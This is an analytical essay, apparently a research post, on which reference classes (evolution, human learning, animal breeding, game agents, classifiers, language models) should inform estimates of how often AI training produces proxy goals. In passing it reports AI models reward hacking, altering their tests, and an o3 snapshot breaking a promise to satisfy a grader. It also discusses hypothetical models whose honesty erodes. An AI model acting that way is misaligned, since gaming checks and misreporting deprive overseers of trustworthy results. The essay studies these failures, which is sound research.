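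If the class is "species with evolved drives", the sample is enormous and the rate of proxy goals is still 100%. Squirrels, beavers and millions of other animals pursue food, warmth or an end to the sound of running water, and none of them wants genetic fitness. The large sample makes this rate look better supported than it is, because these animals can't think of genetic fitness and so couldn't have wanted it. Each result was certain in advance, so adding more species provides no evidence about a system that does understand its objective.

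The cases aren't independent either. Mammal species inherited hunger from common ancestors, much as later versions of ChatGPT inherited the habit of mentioning goblins. Counting individuals instead of species has the same problem. Goodman and colleagues' 13,672 Swedes are a large sample for measuring fertility, but they all belong to one species and lived in one region of one country in the same period. For estimating how often proxy goals arise, they are closer to repeated runs of a single game than to independent cases.

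The base rate changes if we count behaviour instead of motives. Kaplan and colleagues cite extensive research showing that many birds adjust how many eggs they lay to suit the conditions, in ways that tend to maximize the number of surviving young over their lifetimes. The birds don't know they are doing this, but judged by results they count as successes. Beavers do too, except when someone creates a leak they can't hear. A survey of animals in their usual habitats would find that evolved drives mostly serve fitness, while a survey of animals in situations designed to fool them would find that they mostly don't. Neither survey is the obvious one to use for the base rate.

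We could narrow the class to species that understand what selection favours and can act on it. These species most resemble the target system, and they are the only ones that could have adopted the objective but didn't. As far as anyone knows, the class contains only humans, who have belonged to it for less than two centuries.

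## Human learning within a lifetime, and animals bred by people

People who think the evolution argument is too pessimistic often prefer to compare AI training with human learning within a lifetime, or with animal breeding. Neither comparison clearly supports the view that training will produce the intended goal.

### Why a lifetime might be a better guide than evolution

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns like a brain, argued for the comparison with a lifetime's learning in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm edits an inner one. The inner algorithm looks at the pixels and picks moves, and the outer one, usually gradient descent, changes it so that it plays better. The evolution argument treats natural selection as the outer algorithm and the brain as the inner one.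 Byrnes prefers to match them up like this:

| Human intelligence | Pac-Man program |
|---|---|
| Genome | The engineers' code |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |
| Evolution | At most, an automated search over a few settings in the code |

In 2022, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope explicitly discussed which reference class to use. He argued that we want to know how an AI's learning process, reward function and training environment produce its values, and that each of these three has a counterpart in a person's life. Natural selection influences a person's values only indirectly, through the genes. Pope also thinks the small size of the genome matters, because machine learning researchers have found that the number of parameters strongly affects how a system learns.

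Pope also argues that human learning provides more and better evidence than evolution. Humanity evolved once, but there are billions of people, each with a slightly different learning process, reward circuitry and upbringing. Pope grants that they cover only a tiny region of possible minds, but thinks evolution covers an even smaller one. Scientists can also watch people learn today, and sometimes intervene, while they must largely guess at the selection pressures on our ancestors. His last reason is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to attach their values to.

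Billions of human lifetimes provide less evidence than their number suggests, because people inherit nearly the same brain design. They are a bit like one game with billions of random seeds and very varied levels. They provide excellent evidence about how different upbringings lead to different values, which a single run of evolution can't provide, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the learning algorithm changes, as it does between a brain and a language model.

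In 2022, Pope gave rough weights to the sources that should inform our intuitions about training and goals. He gave about 60% to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including economics, politics, game theory, microbial ecology and current machine learning. He described this estimate as not very deeply considered. He later wrote that he had since learned more about inductive biases and the theory of deep learning, and had shifted his weights "quite a lot" towards machine learning results, but he gave no new figures.

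These are weights on kinds of evidence, and we still need to know what rate of proxy goals human learning supports.

### The button most people would refuse

People don't pursue their training objective if that objective is the activation of their reward circuitry. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate someone's reward circuitry to the maximum but also do something terrible, such as kill a beloved family member. Most people wouldn't press it, because they would act on the values they had acquired earlier in life.

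This fits the definition of goal misgeneralization quite well. The class that Pope prefers therefore has a very high rate of proxy goals when judged by the training objective, as evolution does. Pope says he isn't claiming that people are aligned with their reward or that alignment is easy.

Pope finds the comparison encouraging mainly because people's values usually have a lot in common with the experiences they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, or one in which they suffer. Pope thinks this would still be true if the person became enormously powerful, although he expects that many people would harm themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds. The evolution argument suggests that the goals we get from training may not visibly resemble what we trained for, but ordinary human lives suggest a much closer relationship.

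The refusal is also roughly what an AI developer would hope for. Developers use reward to teach a system something other than wanting reward, such as writing good software or telling the truth. An agent that wanted the reward itself would press the button whenever it could. The late o3 snapshot looks uncomfortably like such an agent, because it broke its promise when it believed its grader rewarded finishing tasks. An agent that refused because it cared about the person who would die has failed at the training objective but may have met the goal its developers intended.

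Others are less reassured, because people come to value whatever happened to accompany reward in their lives, and nobody chose what those things would be. One commenter on *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, prefers the comparison with a baby's brain but doubts that it weakens the pessimistic argument much. The commenter says that predicting sights and sounds was probably a large part of their brain's training signal, yet they don't value accurate prediction for its own sake. Another reader objected that anyone would be upset to start hallucinating all the time. The commenter replied that people would be upset only because accurate perception is useful for other things.

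Pope also argues that people tend to value things that are easy to form a concept of, like dogs or sweets. A reader objected that many people care about doing what is right, and even philosophers disagree about what that is. If an AI's training data fit several rival ideas of what is right, it's unclear why the AI would end up with the one its developers intended.

The button example also differs from training because the person considers the offer *before* receiving any of the reward, and can turn it down. Byrnes makes a similar point about cocaine, which he has no desire to take, and says that any theory of reinforcement learning that predicts he would want it is wrong. But someone who has already taken cocaine many times may want it very much. In reinforcement learning, an agent that finds an exploit by chance gets the reward and is changed by it, whether or not it would have chosen the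 exploit in advance. The models that Redwood Research trained to alter their tests are closer to the person who has already pressed the button, and at least one of them became far more responsive to graders in general.

So far the standard has been reward, but we could instead use what parents want, since they are the closest thing to designers in this comparison. Many children absorb their parents' values, while others learn to look obedient but develop quite different values. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that parents can't change the brain's reward triggers, some of which reward cheating, lying or making other people feel small, whereas AI developers can choose what to reward. A child who turns out cruel despite a good upbringing is therefore weaker evidence about AI, although developers may also choose rewards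 badly.

### The designer who went away

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it. But he draws a more worrying conclusion from human learning. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. She gave them a learning algorithm and some innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tested them in Africa at the time, adjusted the design until it worked, and then left them alone until 2025.

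Ev corresponds to the programmers of a future AI, and human learning corresponds to its training. On her return, she finds that people still like sweet food and sex, so in a sense her design still works. She also finds that the drives she intended for exploring the landscape now lead people to play video games indoors, and that some people take drugs to suppress the appetites she gave them. Byrnes argues that Ev would be surprised. He doesn't claim to know whether she would be pleased, because she is fictional and we can give her any ultimate aim we like.

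Byrnes also sees a trend in the surprises. Within one lifetime, people often don't want to exploit their own reward systems, but over generations cultures have produced things that trigger innate drives more and more directly, such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl. He worries that AI companions will do this with the social drives behind friendship and love.

This story slightly changes the reference class. The change from hunting antelope to playing video games took thousands of generations, as people added to what earlier people knew. The unit is now human civilization, so we are back to a single case. Someone who cites both Pope's billions of people and Ev's surprise in the same argument is counting individuals in the first and civilizations in the second.

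Byrnes accepts that the comparison also fails because Ev never supervised her creations after she left and couldn't look inside their heads, while developers can do both, at least to some extent. He thinks tests before release can't give much confidence in a system that will later have ideas and options nobody foresaw. Supervision while the system runs could help much more, but he doubts that people will be able to keep up.

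A reader was more optimistic, arguing that developers give an AI a far more detailed specification than a few crude drives for food and comfort, and can correct each generation of models before building the next. Byrnes replied that the important question is whether good motives persist once an AI can develop new ideas, discard the bad ones and keep building on the rest without human help. He thought the models available then could not do this to any significant degree, so their good behaviour couldn't answer that question.

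How much this matters depends on how the target system is used. If it stops learning when training ends and works on tasks lasting a few days, it has little opportunity to change as humanity did. If it spends years running an organization and learning from the results, Ev's experience becomes more relevant, and developers would learn less from a check at the end of training.

### Dogs

Unlike natural selection or a reward circuit, a breeder has intentions, so we can ask directly whether the animals turned out as intended. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human preferences, recommended this comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy, mainly because people can deliberately shape AI training. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and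 for accepting correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might work until far beyond present human abilities. This is a thought experiment, and Christiano presents its conclusion as tentative.

Dogs are the nearest thing to a real test. The LessWrong essay on selective breeding notes that dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting cortisol (a stress hormone) than wolves, and that they respond strongly to human faces. It also says that many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and that most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. The essay argues that we should judge dogs by what people wanted from them, such as gentleness, rather than by whether they try to have as many puppies as possible.

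Simplicia, the optimistic character in *The Standard Analogy*, expects that if people bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, the dogs would stay approximately loyal even as they became smarter than us. The essay casts doubt on this, because a superintelligent dog might prefer an owner who played with it more and loved it more deeply than any person could, and it might replace humanity with such owners.

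If dogs want to have a loving owner, rather than to please the particular people they live with, that would be a pure case of goal misgeneralization. The two goals have led to much the same behaviour in every household where people have kept dogs, because no dog has ever been able to make an owner. Dogs therefore count as a success in the situations we have observed, just as the CoinRun agent did while the coin stayed at the end of the level.

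### Hens

Simplicia's opponent, Doomimir, answers with two examples of selective breeding that failed. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the chickens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive birds that made their neighbours less productive.

Simplicia accepts both examples but thinks they show only that selection surprises "a designer that hasn't thought carefully" about what it favours. For the hens, she seems to be right, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let d_i be the effect of hen i's genes on her own laying, and s_i their effect on the laying of each of her cage-mates. Leaving out chance and the baseline that all hens share, her recorded output is

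y_i = d_i + Σ_{j≠i} s_j

Her own s_i doesn't appear in this sum. It appears only in the records of the other hens. In a cage of n hens, her total contribution is

d_i + (n − 1)s_i

Suppose peaceful hens lay 200 eggs a year in cages of five, and a bully lays 20 more but makes each cage-mate lay 10 fewer. A breeder who compares individual hens picks the first bully because she lays 220. But her cage's total has dropped from 1,000 eggs to 980. Once every hen is a bully, each gains 20 eggs and loses 40, so she lays 180 and the cage produces 900. These numbers are invented, but the effects on cage-mates are large in real flocks. Geneticists studying three lines of laying hens found that social interactions accounted for about two-thirds of the heritable variation in survival time.

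The bullying hens are a case of reward misspecification, like the coding models that edit their tests. If so, a better breeding criterion should produce better hens.

Muir (1996) tested such a criterion in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*. The experiment began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, a common laying breed. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together in a cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group did. An unselected line, housed one bird to a cage, served as a control.

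| Selected line, in group cages | At the start of the comparison | By generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% (generation 2) | 8.8% |
| Days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Daily rate of lay | 52% | 68% |

The selected hens were now dying at about the same rate as control hens that had no cage-mates to attack them (9.1%). Muir suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim the beaks of such birds. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, which Muir found the most surprising result. The hens lived about twice as long within the year and laid about 30% more eggs per day, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

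The control hens lived alone, so comparing the two lines can't rule out that something else in the group cages also improved between generations. But only a very large improvement could explain a fall in mortality from 68% to 8.8%, so the result is good evidence that changing what a breeder selects can change the outcome dramatically. It isn't evidence about what hens want, because we can't tell from mortality figures whether the hens became less inclined to attack or just worse at it.

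Muir also had an advantage that AI developers may lack, because the fault in the old criterion showed up as dead hens, which are easy to count. Rewarding a team of AI agents for its joint output might similarly discourage them from sabotaging each other, but it wouldn't discourage an exploit that raises the whole team's score.

### How far breeding resembles training

Simplicia uses farming to question the verdict on evolution too. Cows that give more milk leave more calves, so we could say that farmers breed cows for fitness, but people say they breed them for milk. In the same way, we could say that evolution selected humans for mating, hunting, making allies and avoiding disease, and people do want roughly those things. Described this way, evolution looks like something closer to a success than a failure, although the facts are the same. However, a farmer wants milk before seeing how the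 calves turn out, whereas we list what evolution selected for afterwards, partly by looking at what people want.

Breeding is also a much weaker tool than AI training. Breeders can only work with variation that turns up in their animals and must wait a generation for each step, whereas developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want. Simplicia remarks that nobody could breed an animal to speak perfect English as language models do. If breeders succeed fairly often despite these limits, developers might do better.

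A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking unofficially, thinks the difference supports the opposite conclusion. A breeder starts with a dog, whose basic nature is already known, and can change it only so much in a few generations. Even then there are surprises. Bulldogs and pugs got the faces that breeders wanted, but also breathing problems. The staff member compares AI training to the selection that made tigers bright orange. Their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing selected against a colour that stands out to humans. An AI could likewise acquire strange traits wherever its developers' tests can't detect them, and it could vary in many more ways than a dog.

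Davis replied that even if many strange systems *could* pass a test, training wouldn't necessarily produce one. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their data, so we need to ask which rule is simplest. The staff member agreed that this tendency exists but thought it too weak to remove the problem. Davis accepts that a network may generalize badly if developers don't know which data to choose. The disagreement is therefore about inductive biases, as it was for the stars and moons, and we can't learn much about a neural network's biases from pugs or tigers.

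Nobody has a census of breeding programmes from which to calculate a base rate for this class. The animals around us are a poor sample, because breeders remove the ones that disappoint them and people rarely keep breeds that attack their owners. Developers also discard models that fail their tests, so released models may give too favourable a picture of the training process that produced them. Anyone making a fair count would have to include the discarded lines and decide whether an aggressive flock that a breeder later corrects is a failure, a success, or one of each.

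## Which features should decide whether a case counts

A maze-running agent, an X-ray classifier, a coding model, the human species, a single human life and a flock of hens don't have much in common. We need some rule about which similarities matter before we can decide which of these cases should inform an estimate about the target system. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed general rules, but these help less than one might hope.

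### Narrow classes, uniform classes and swappable cases

The best-known rule, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave in 1949, is to use the narrowest class for which you have reliable statistics. Thorn illustrates it in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* with the chance that a neighbour's dachshund has fleas. Someone who knows the share of dogs with fleas and the share of dachshunds with fleas should use the figure for dachshunds.

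For the target system, the narrowest useful class is something like "pretrained models given months of reinforcement learning on long tasks", and nobody has reliable statistics for it. We have to use broader classes, but the system belongs to several that overlap and have different rates, as Venn's consumptive Englishman did. Thorn gives the example of a dog, Flint, who is both a small-breed dog and a boarhound, and supposes that 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to be twelve. Reichenbach advised forming no judgement in such cases, but Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude that Flint's probability of living to twelve is between 40% and 60%. Here, the same approach would give a range from under 1% (o3's rate of reward hacking on one set of tasks) to 100% (evolved species), which is too wide to be useful.

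Reichenbach's rule also needs a way to rule out classes too narrow to be informative. The narrowest class containing Flint is Flint alone, where the frequency is either 0 or 1 and nobody knows which. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed representing such a frequency as an interval, here [0, 1]. Under his proposal, a narrow class overrides a broad one unless the narrow class's interval contains the broad class's whole interval.

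Suppose that 30% of current coding agents pursue proxies, and that the rate for agents trained to run companies could be anything from 0 to 100%. Kyburg's rule lets us use the 30% figure for the company-running agents. Now suppose Hubinger's argument about long-term tasks convinces us that their rate is at least 50%. That range excludes 30%, so we can no longer use the figure for current agents. If the argument had worried us without narrowing the range, we could still use it. Thorn thinks Kyburg's condition allows some inferences it should block, so this is only a rough guide.

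A worse reference class consists of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before they were twelve. It is narrower than the class of all dachshunds and has good statistics, but they are useless because the other dogs were chosen by when they died. A collection of published AI failures has the same defect, because its cases were chosen for having failed.

Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, recommended the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no relevant feature divides it into parts with different frequencies. Most of the classes we have considered fail this requirement. The class of CoinRun agents fails because the frequency of proxy goals depends on whether any training levels had a displaced coin. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, point out that nobody can confirm with finite data that a class is homogeneous, because the requirement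 covers every possible way of dividing it. Salmon's rule is still useful for rejecting classes, since one feature that divides a class into parts with different frequencies is enough to show that the class is too broad.

Statisticians often rely on exchangeability, an idea associated with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Two cases are exchangeable for someone if swapping their outcomes wouldn't change the probability that person assigns. If 1 stands for a proxy goal and 0 for none, then

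P(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0) = P(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1)

Two cases belong in the same reference class if someone who heard that exactly one of them had learned a proxy would have no view about which. Two CoinRun agents that differ only in their random seeds easily meet this condition, but a CoinRun agent and a coding model don't. A person therefore has to judge whether cases are comparable before counting them.

The essay *The Outside View's Domain* makes fun of treating cases as alike without checking whether they are. In its dialogue, Plato argues that life and death must arise from each other because sleeping and waking do. When Phaecrinon objects that these are different things, Plato replies that researchers have found the "outside view", which predicts from similar past cases, to be more accurate than reasoning about the details. Phaecrinon is plainly right. But someone whose project is running late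 can also find some way it differs from every earlier project, so we need a way to tell which differences matter.

### Many forecasts and one forecast

Roth and Tolbert argue that better statistics solve the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions, but not when someone makes only one.

Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will return within 12 weeks. Both fit the hospital's records, but they often disagree. Among patients for whom the first model gives a much higher probability, its average is 30% and the second model's is 10%. The true rate can't match both averages. If 12% of these patients return, the first model is wrong about this group, and the hospital can correct it. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process ends with two models that rarely disagree by much. In Roth and Tolbert's example,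 on the order of 34,000 cases would bring the models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of patients.

This works because the hospital can check a *group* of disputed patients. A single patient either returns or doesn't, and either result is compatible with both 10% and 30%. The target system is like the single patient, except that we also lack thousands of similar systems whose goals we know. Developers could use these methods to predict how often a released model will exploit its tests across millions of tasks, if the tasks they check resemble the later ones. But they can't use them to decide whether to group the next model with mazes or with people.

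### What forecasters gain from analogies

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested how well experts can forecast from a few imperfect comparisons. Experts predicted decisions in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Some simply made a prediction. Others listed similar conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the conflict they were predicting. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for the unaided experts. Accuracy was 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

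In their 2004 working paper of the same title, Green and Armstrong report that guessing would have been right 28% of the time and that the figure of 60% comes from only 23 forecasts. They also tried four ways of using all 210 analogies, three of which weighted them by similarity, but accuracy fell to 39% or 40%. However, experts who knew several analogies did better than those who knew one (56% against 38%), even though the forecast used only the closest analogy. Presumably someone who knows several cases can pick a better one.

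Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, got results more favourable to large classes. In a study of private-equity investment decisions, a reference class worked better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In a second study, they forecast a film's revenue from the revenues y of earlier films, each weighted by its similarity s to the new one:

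forecast = Σ s_i y_i / Σ s_i

In *Deciding How to Decide*, Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013) describe forecasts for 19 new films. Ordinary moviegoers read a short summary of each film and judged how similar it was to earlier releases. Forecasts based on these judgments were on average twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise at a private-equity company. A group's median expected return on a current investment was about 50%, more than double the return on the most similar investments. The article doesn't report what the investment eventually earned.

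Weighting many cases beat the alternatives for films but did worse than using the closest case for conflicts, possibly because the films were all competing for the same kind of audience, and moviegoers have a good sense of which features sell tickets. The conflicts had less in common, so the extra cases may have added more noise than information. Proxy goals seem more like the conflicts in this respect, which is a reason to be wary of averaging everything. Nobody knows AI goals as well as moviegoers know films, so people's ratings of overall similarity probably aren't very useful.

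The closest case can also mislead. Green and Armstrong describe how American officials approved an oil refinery in Maine by comparing it with Milford Haven in Britain. Other researchers noted at the time that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. The record of present language models may also be too short to rely on, if Hubinger is right that they haven't yet faced the conditions most likely to produce dangerous goals.

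### A test for features

I suggest judging each feature by its effect: a feature matters if changing it, while leaving everything else alone, changes how often proxies result. If F is the feature and K is everything else, then F matters when

P(proxy | set F = a, K) ≠ P(proxy | set F = b, K)

The features that decide whether a case counts should affect how often agents learn proxies, not just correlate with it. For example, a record might contain more proxies from games with green backgrounds only because one laboratory likes green and never moves its coins. Repainting the games wouldn't change what the agents learn, so choosing cases by background would mean relying on a shortcut, much as the pneumonia network relied on the hospital.

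The size of a feature's effect also matters, and it can depend on other features. For example, moving the coin in a few training levels helps only if the reward is still for reaching the coin. A feature can also pass the test even if people don't usually use it to describe a class. Prompt wording passes easily, given how much it changed GPT-5's cheating. The test therefore can't produce a complete list of features, but it can show which ones deserve the most attention.

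### Features with experimental support

The best-supported feature is whether the proxy and the intended goal diverged in training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to change what the agent pursued. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same kind of effect in three mazes, and Zech and colleagues found a similar one in X-ray classifiers.

The deciding feature should be how often pursuing the proxy in training earns the system less reward than it could have earned. Variety in training doesn't guarantee that this happens. If the cheese is always in the same corner, an agent trained on a thousand differently shaped mazes loses no reward by heading for the corner. Harder training doesn't guarantee it either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an agent trained against an adversary that simply minimizes its reward can still learn a proxy goal. The adversary can pick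 levels where no agent could score well, and these needn't be levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

*Whether the training objective was correct* also passes. Muir's hens stopped dying in large numbers after he changed what he selected for. The models that Redwood Research rewarded for altering tests learned to alter them, and then focused more on graders when answering an unrelated question. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Muir measured deaths rather than motives and Redwood studied only two models. The direction of the effect also depends on whether we judge a system by its designers' intentions or by its training objective.

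*How a case came to be recorded* doesn't affect what the agent learned, so strictly speaking this feature fails the test. But it does affect how often proxy goals appear in the record. If 10 of 100 agents have proxy goals, and researchers write up all 10 but only 10 of the other 90, the rate in the record is 50% instead of 10%. The remedy is to find the missing cases or adjust for them. Putting published and unpublished agents in separate classes wouldn't help, because the target system belongs to neither.

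### Features that rest mostly on argument

Critics of the evolution comparison usually emphasize *how directly the process shapes decisions*, since genes only build a learner while gradient descent changes the network itself. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, notes that AI development involves both kinds of process. Besides using gradient descent, the company tries out different models, architectures and training methods, which Kokotajlo compares to natural selection. Training is therefore not purely direct, especially if a company discards many models before releasing one.

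An experiment that seems to bear on this feature is Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They trained language models with a method loosely based on evolution. It makes a population of copies of the network (30 were enough), adds random noise ε_n to every parameter of each copy, and scores the results. It then moves the original parameters θ towards the noise that scored well:

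θ_new = θ_old + α (1/N) Σ R_n ε_n

Here N is the number of copies, R_n is the normalized score of copy n, and α sets the size of the step. When Qiu and colleagues trained models to be concise, the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless a penalty was added, but those trained with the evolutionary method didn't. They think this is because the evolutionary method improves the average score of many slightly different networks, so an exploit that works for only one of them is unlikely to last.

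This result shows that the choice of training algorithm can affect reward hacking, at least in this task. It is the opposite of what someone might expect from human evolution, but it hardly tests the critics' claim, because both methods change the parameters that determine the decisions and neither builds a learner that then acquires its own values.

One feature is *whether the learner could represent the intended goal when its motives formed*. Some object to counting human evolution because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. A system very plausibly can't adopt a goal it can't represent, so gaining that ability must matter to some extent, but it's unclear how much. RoBERTa's extra pretraining seemed to help with only some shortcuts, and RoBERTa also differed from BERT in other ways.

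Kokotajlo describes how a system might learn the right concept first and still lose the goal. Pretraining gives it human concepts, and further training teaches it to act as an honest assistant. Reinforcement learning on long tasks then rewards it for completing them, and its concept of honesty loosens until it no longer counts convenient phrasing as lying. This account is hypothetical. An obvious test would be to give the same reinforcement learning to two networks, only one of them pretrained, and count the proxy goals in each.

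*Whether the system has goals* determines what we can count, since a classifier can rely on a shortcut without having a goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning but emphasize shortcut *reward functions*. Treating the two as one class assumes that whatever leads classifiers to learn shortcuts also leads agents to learn proxy goals about as often. That may be right, but a high rate of shortcuts among photo classifiers doesn't establish it.

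*How general the system's abilities are* could raise or lower the rate. A more general system can notice more proxies and reach more situations that its training didn't cover, but it also understands its instructions better. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a future model called Agent-3 trains mostly on short tasks but can work for weeks, so much of what it does is unlike anything that training rewarded or corrected. Among current models, cheating doesn't consistently rise or fall with capability.

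### The cases side by side

The table compares the six kinds of cases with the target system. Many entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Did training penalize the proxy? | Was the objective correct? | How directly does the process shape decisions? | Could the learner represent the intended goal in time? | Does it have goals? | Abilities | How cases were recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
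| Game-playing agents | Never or rarely, by design | Usually | Directly | Hardly | Arguably | One game | Mostly built to show failure |
| Classifiers | Often too little | Usually | Directly | Sometimes | Not in the ordinary sense | One task | Famous failures and some systematic reviews |
| Language models | Often unknown; leaky tasks reward it | Often not | Directly | Yes | Disputed | Broad | Audits, and tests built to tempt them |
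| Human evolution | Rarely until recently | By assumption | Through genes that build a learner | No | Yes | Broad | One species |
| Human lifetimes | Depends on upbringing | No clear designer | Directly | For many goals | Yes | Broad | Everyday observation |
| Bred animals | Sometimes | Not for the first hens | Through genes | No | Yes | Narrow | Surviving breeds and known failures |
| Target system | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly directly | Very likely | Probably | Broad | No cases yet |

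Language models match the target in more columns than any other case does. But counting matches would weight every column equally, which the experiments don't justify. The target's values are unknown in the two training columns that have the best experimental support.

Those two features are also the easiest to investigate, at least for the company training the model. Its engineers could list the proxies that seem most likely, such as passing tests or pleasing graders, and measure how often each one earns reward when the intended behaviour would not. They would miss some proxies, but even an incomplete list would probably help more than further argument about whether neural networks are like people.

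### One class or several

The best argument for pooling all the cases is that success in training never determines behaviour elsewhere. Kokotajlo points out that the mouse in the cheese maze would have scored just as well in training if it had learned to get cheese in the top right and *avoid* it everywhere else. The X-ray network, the squirrel and the coding model also came out of processes that tested them in a limited range of situations, where many other ways of behaving would have done just as well.

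Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument for ordinary training. "Never" is a little too strong, because they also give a guarantee for training against the worst cases. But no company can meet the conditions of that guarantee for an agent that acts in the whole world, so the argument still holds.

Pooling also makes it harder to explain away unwelcome cases. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was working with a team on a new school curriculum. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked an experienced member about similar teams, and he recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. The experienced member had known about these cases but hadn't used them in his own forecast.

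The argument for splitting is that the *rate* of proxies depends on features that differ between the cases. The argument for pooling shows only that a proxy is possible in all of them. Insurers charge more for a house with a thatched roof, even though any house can burn down. If moving a few coins can change the outcome when the game and the kind of network stay the same, we have no reason to expect games, hens and humans to share a rate.

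I think we should split cases rather than pool them when estimating how often proxy goals arise. Pooling is reasonable if we only want to know whether the target *could* learn a proxy, which it clearly could. For a rate, we should at least separate cases by whether training penalized the proxy and whether the objective was correct. We can't keep dividing forever, because no case matches the target in every respect. It makes sense to stop when another division wouldn't change the estimate much or would leave too few cases to estimate anything.

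### Today's AIs or powerful agents

Kokotajlo describes three ways to reason about powerful future agents and recommends trying all of them. We can use formal models, such as the theory of agents that maximize expected utility. We can compare future agents with today's AIs, which are weaker and less general. Or we can compare them with powerful agents that already exist, such as humans and organizations.

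Organizations fill a gap in the table. A company with a humanitarian mission can represent its intended goal from the day it writes the mission down, so if it drifts, the cause isn't a missing concept. Kokotajlo suggests that such companies often rule out options that obviously conflict with the mission and then choose the most profitable one left. But the market never rewarded the mission, so this looks more like reward misspecification than goal misgeneralization. Kokotajlo also presents this as a familiar pattern and doesn't count how many companies follow it.

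Yes-or-no counting doesn't suit a company that follows its mission in clear cases and pursues profit in unclear ones, because it is neither clearly a success nor clearly a failure. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each thought it at least 80% likely that such a conditional mixture would feature prominently in Agent-3's goals. They agreed less about the category of proxies and generally useful goals, such as gathering resources, which two of them gave 50% and the other gave 80%. (They counted the pursuit of reward separately, although it would often be a proxy goal in the sense used here.) Forecasters who use several kinds of comparison evidently still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

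Today's AIs should get more weight than humans or organizations if features are judged by how much they affect the frequency of proxy goals. Researchers can change how these systems are trained and observe the effect, and the features with the best experimental support concern training. Humans and organizations matter more if general abilities and long-term plans change the rate a great deal, but the case for that so far rests mainly on argument. AIs have also become more like humans and organizations since Kokotajlo wrote in April 2025, because they can now complete much longer tasks. If this continues, researchers will be able to test directly whether generality matters by varying how AIs are trained, instead of inferring it from people and companies.

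## How far the estimate moves with the class chosen

Anyone who wants a number for the target system has to turn a short list of cases into a probability. Langosco and colleagues found a proxy goal in all four of their game settings, so the raw frequency is 100%, but four cases can't justify certainty about a fifth. A common remedy is to start with a spread of probability over every possible rate and let the cases reshape it. If the starting spread is the one that statisticians call Beta(0.5, 0.5), then k proxy cases out of n give an estimate of

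(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The formula adds half a proxy case and half a success to the record, so it gives 0.5 when there are no cases. With hundreds of cases, the addition hardly changes the estimate.

### Three classes, four answers

We can apply this formula to three classes: the four game experiments, human evolution counted as a single case that produced a proxy goal, and an invented class. For the invented class, suppose somebody picked 20 trained agents without knowing their goals, then found that 3 had learned a proxy.

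| Class | Proxy cases | All cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game experiments | 4 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Human evolution | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Invented sample | 3 | 20 | 0.17 |
| All three pooled | 8 | 25 | 0.33 |

None of these estimates is a finding about AI, although the arithmetic is correct in every row. The 0.17 is for agents that don't exist, and the 0.90 comes from experiments that researchers designed to produce a proxy. If 16 similar agents had learned the intended goal and nobody had written them up, including them would lower the 0.90 to 4.5/21, or 0.21. Counting training runs instead of games would raise the estimate. Ten runs of each game, all with the same result, would give 40.5/41, or 0.99, although we would learn almost nothing about a fifth game from the extra runs.

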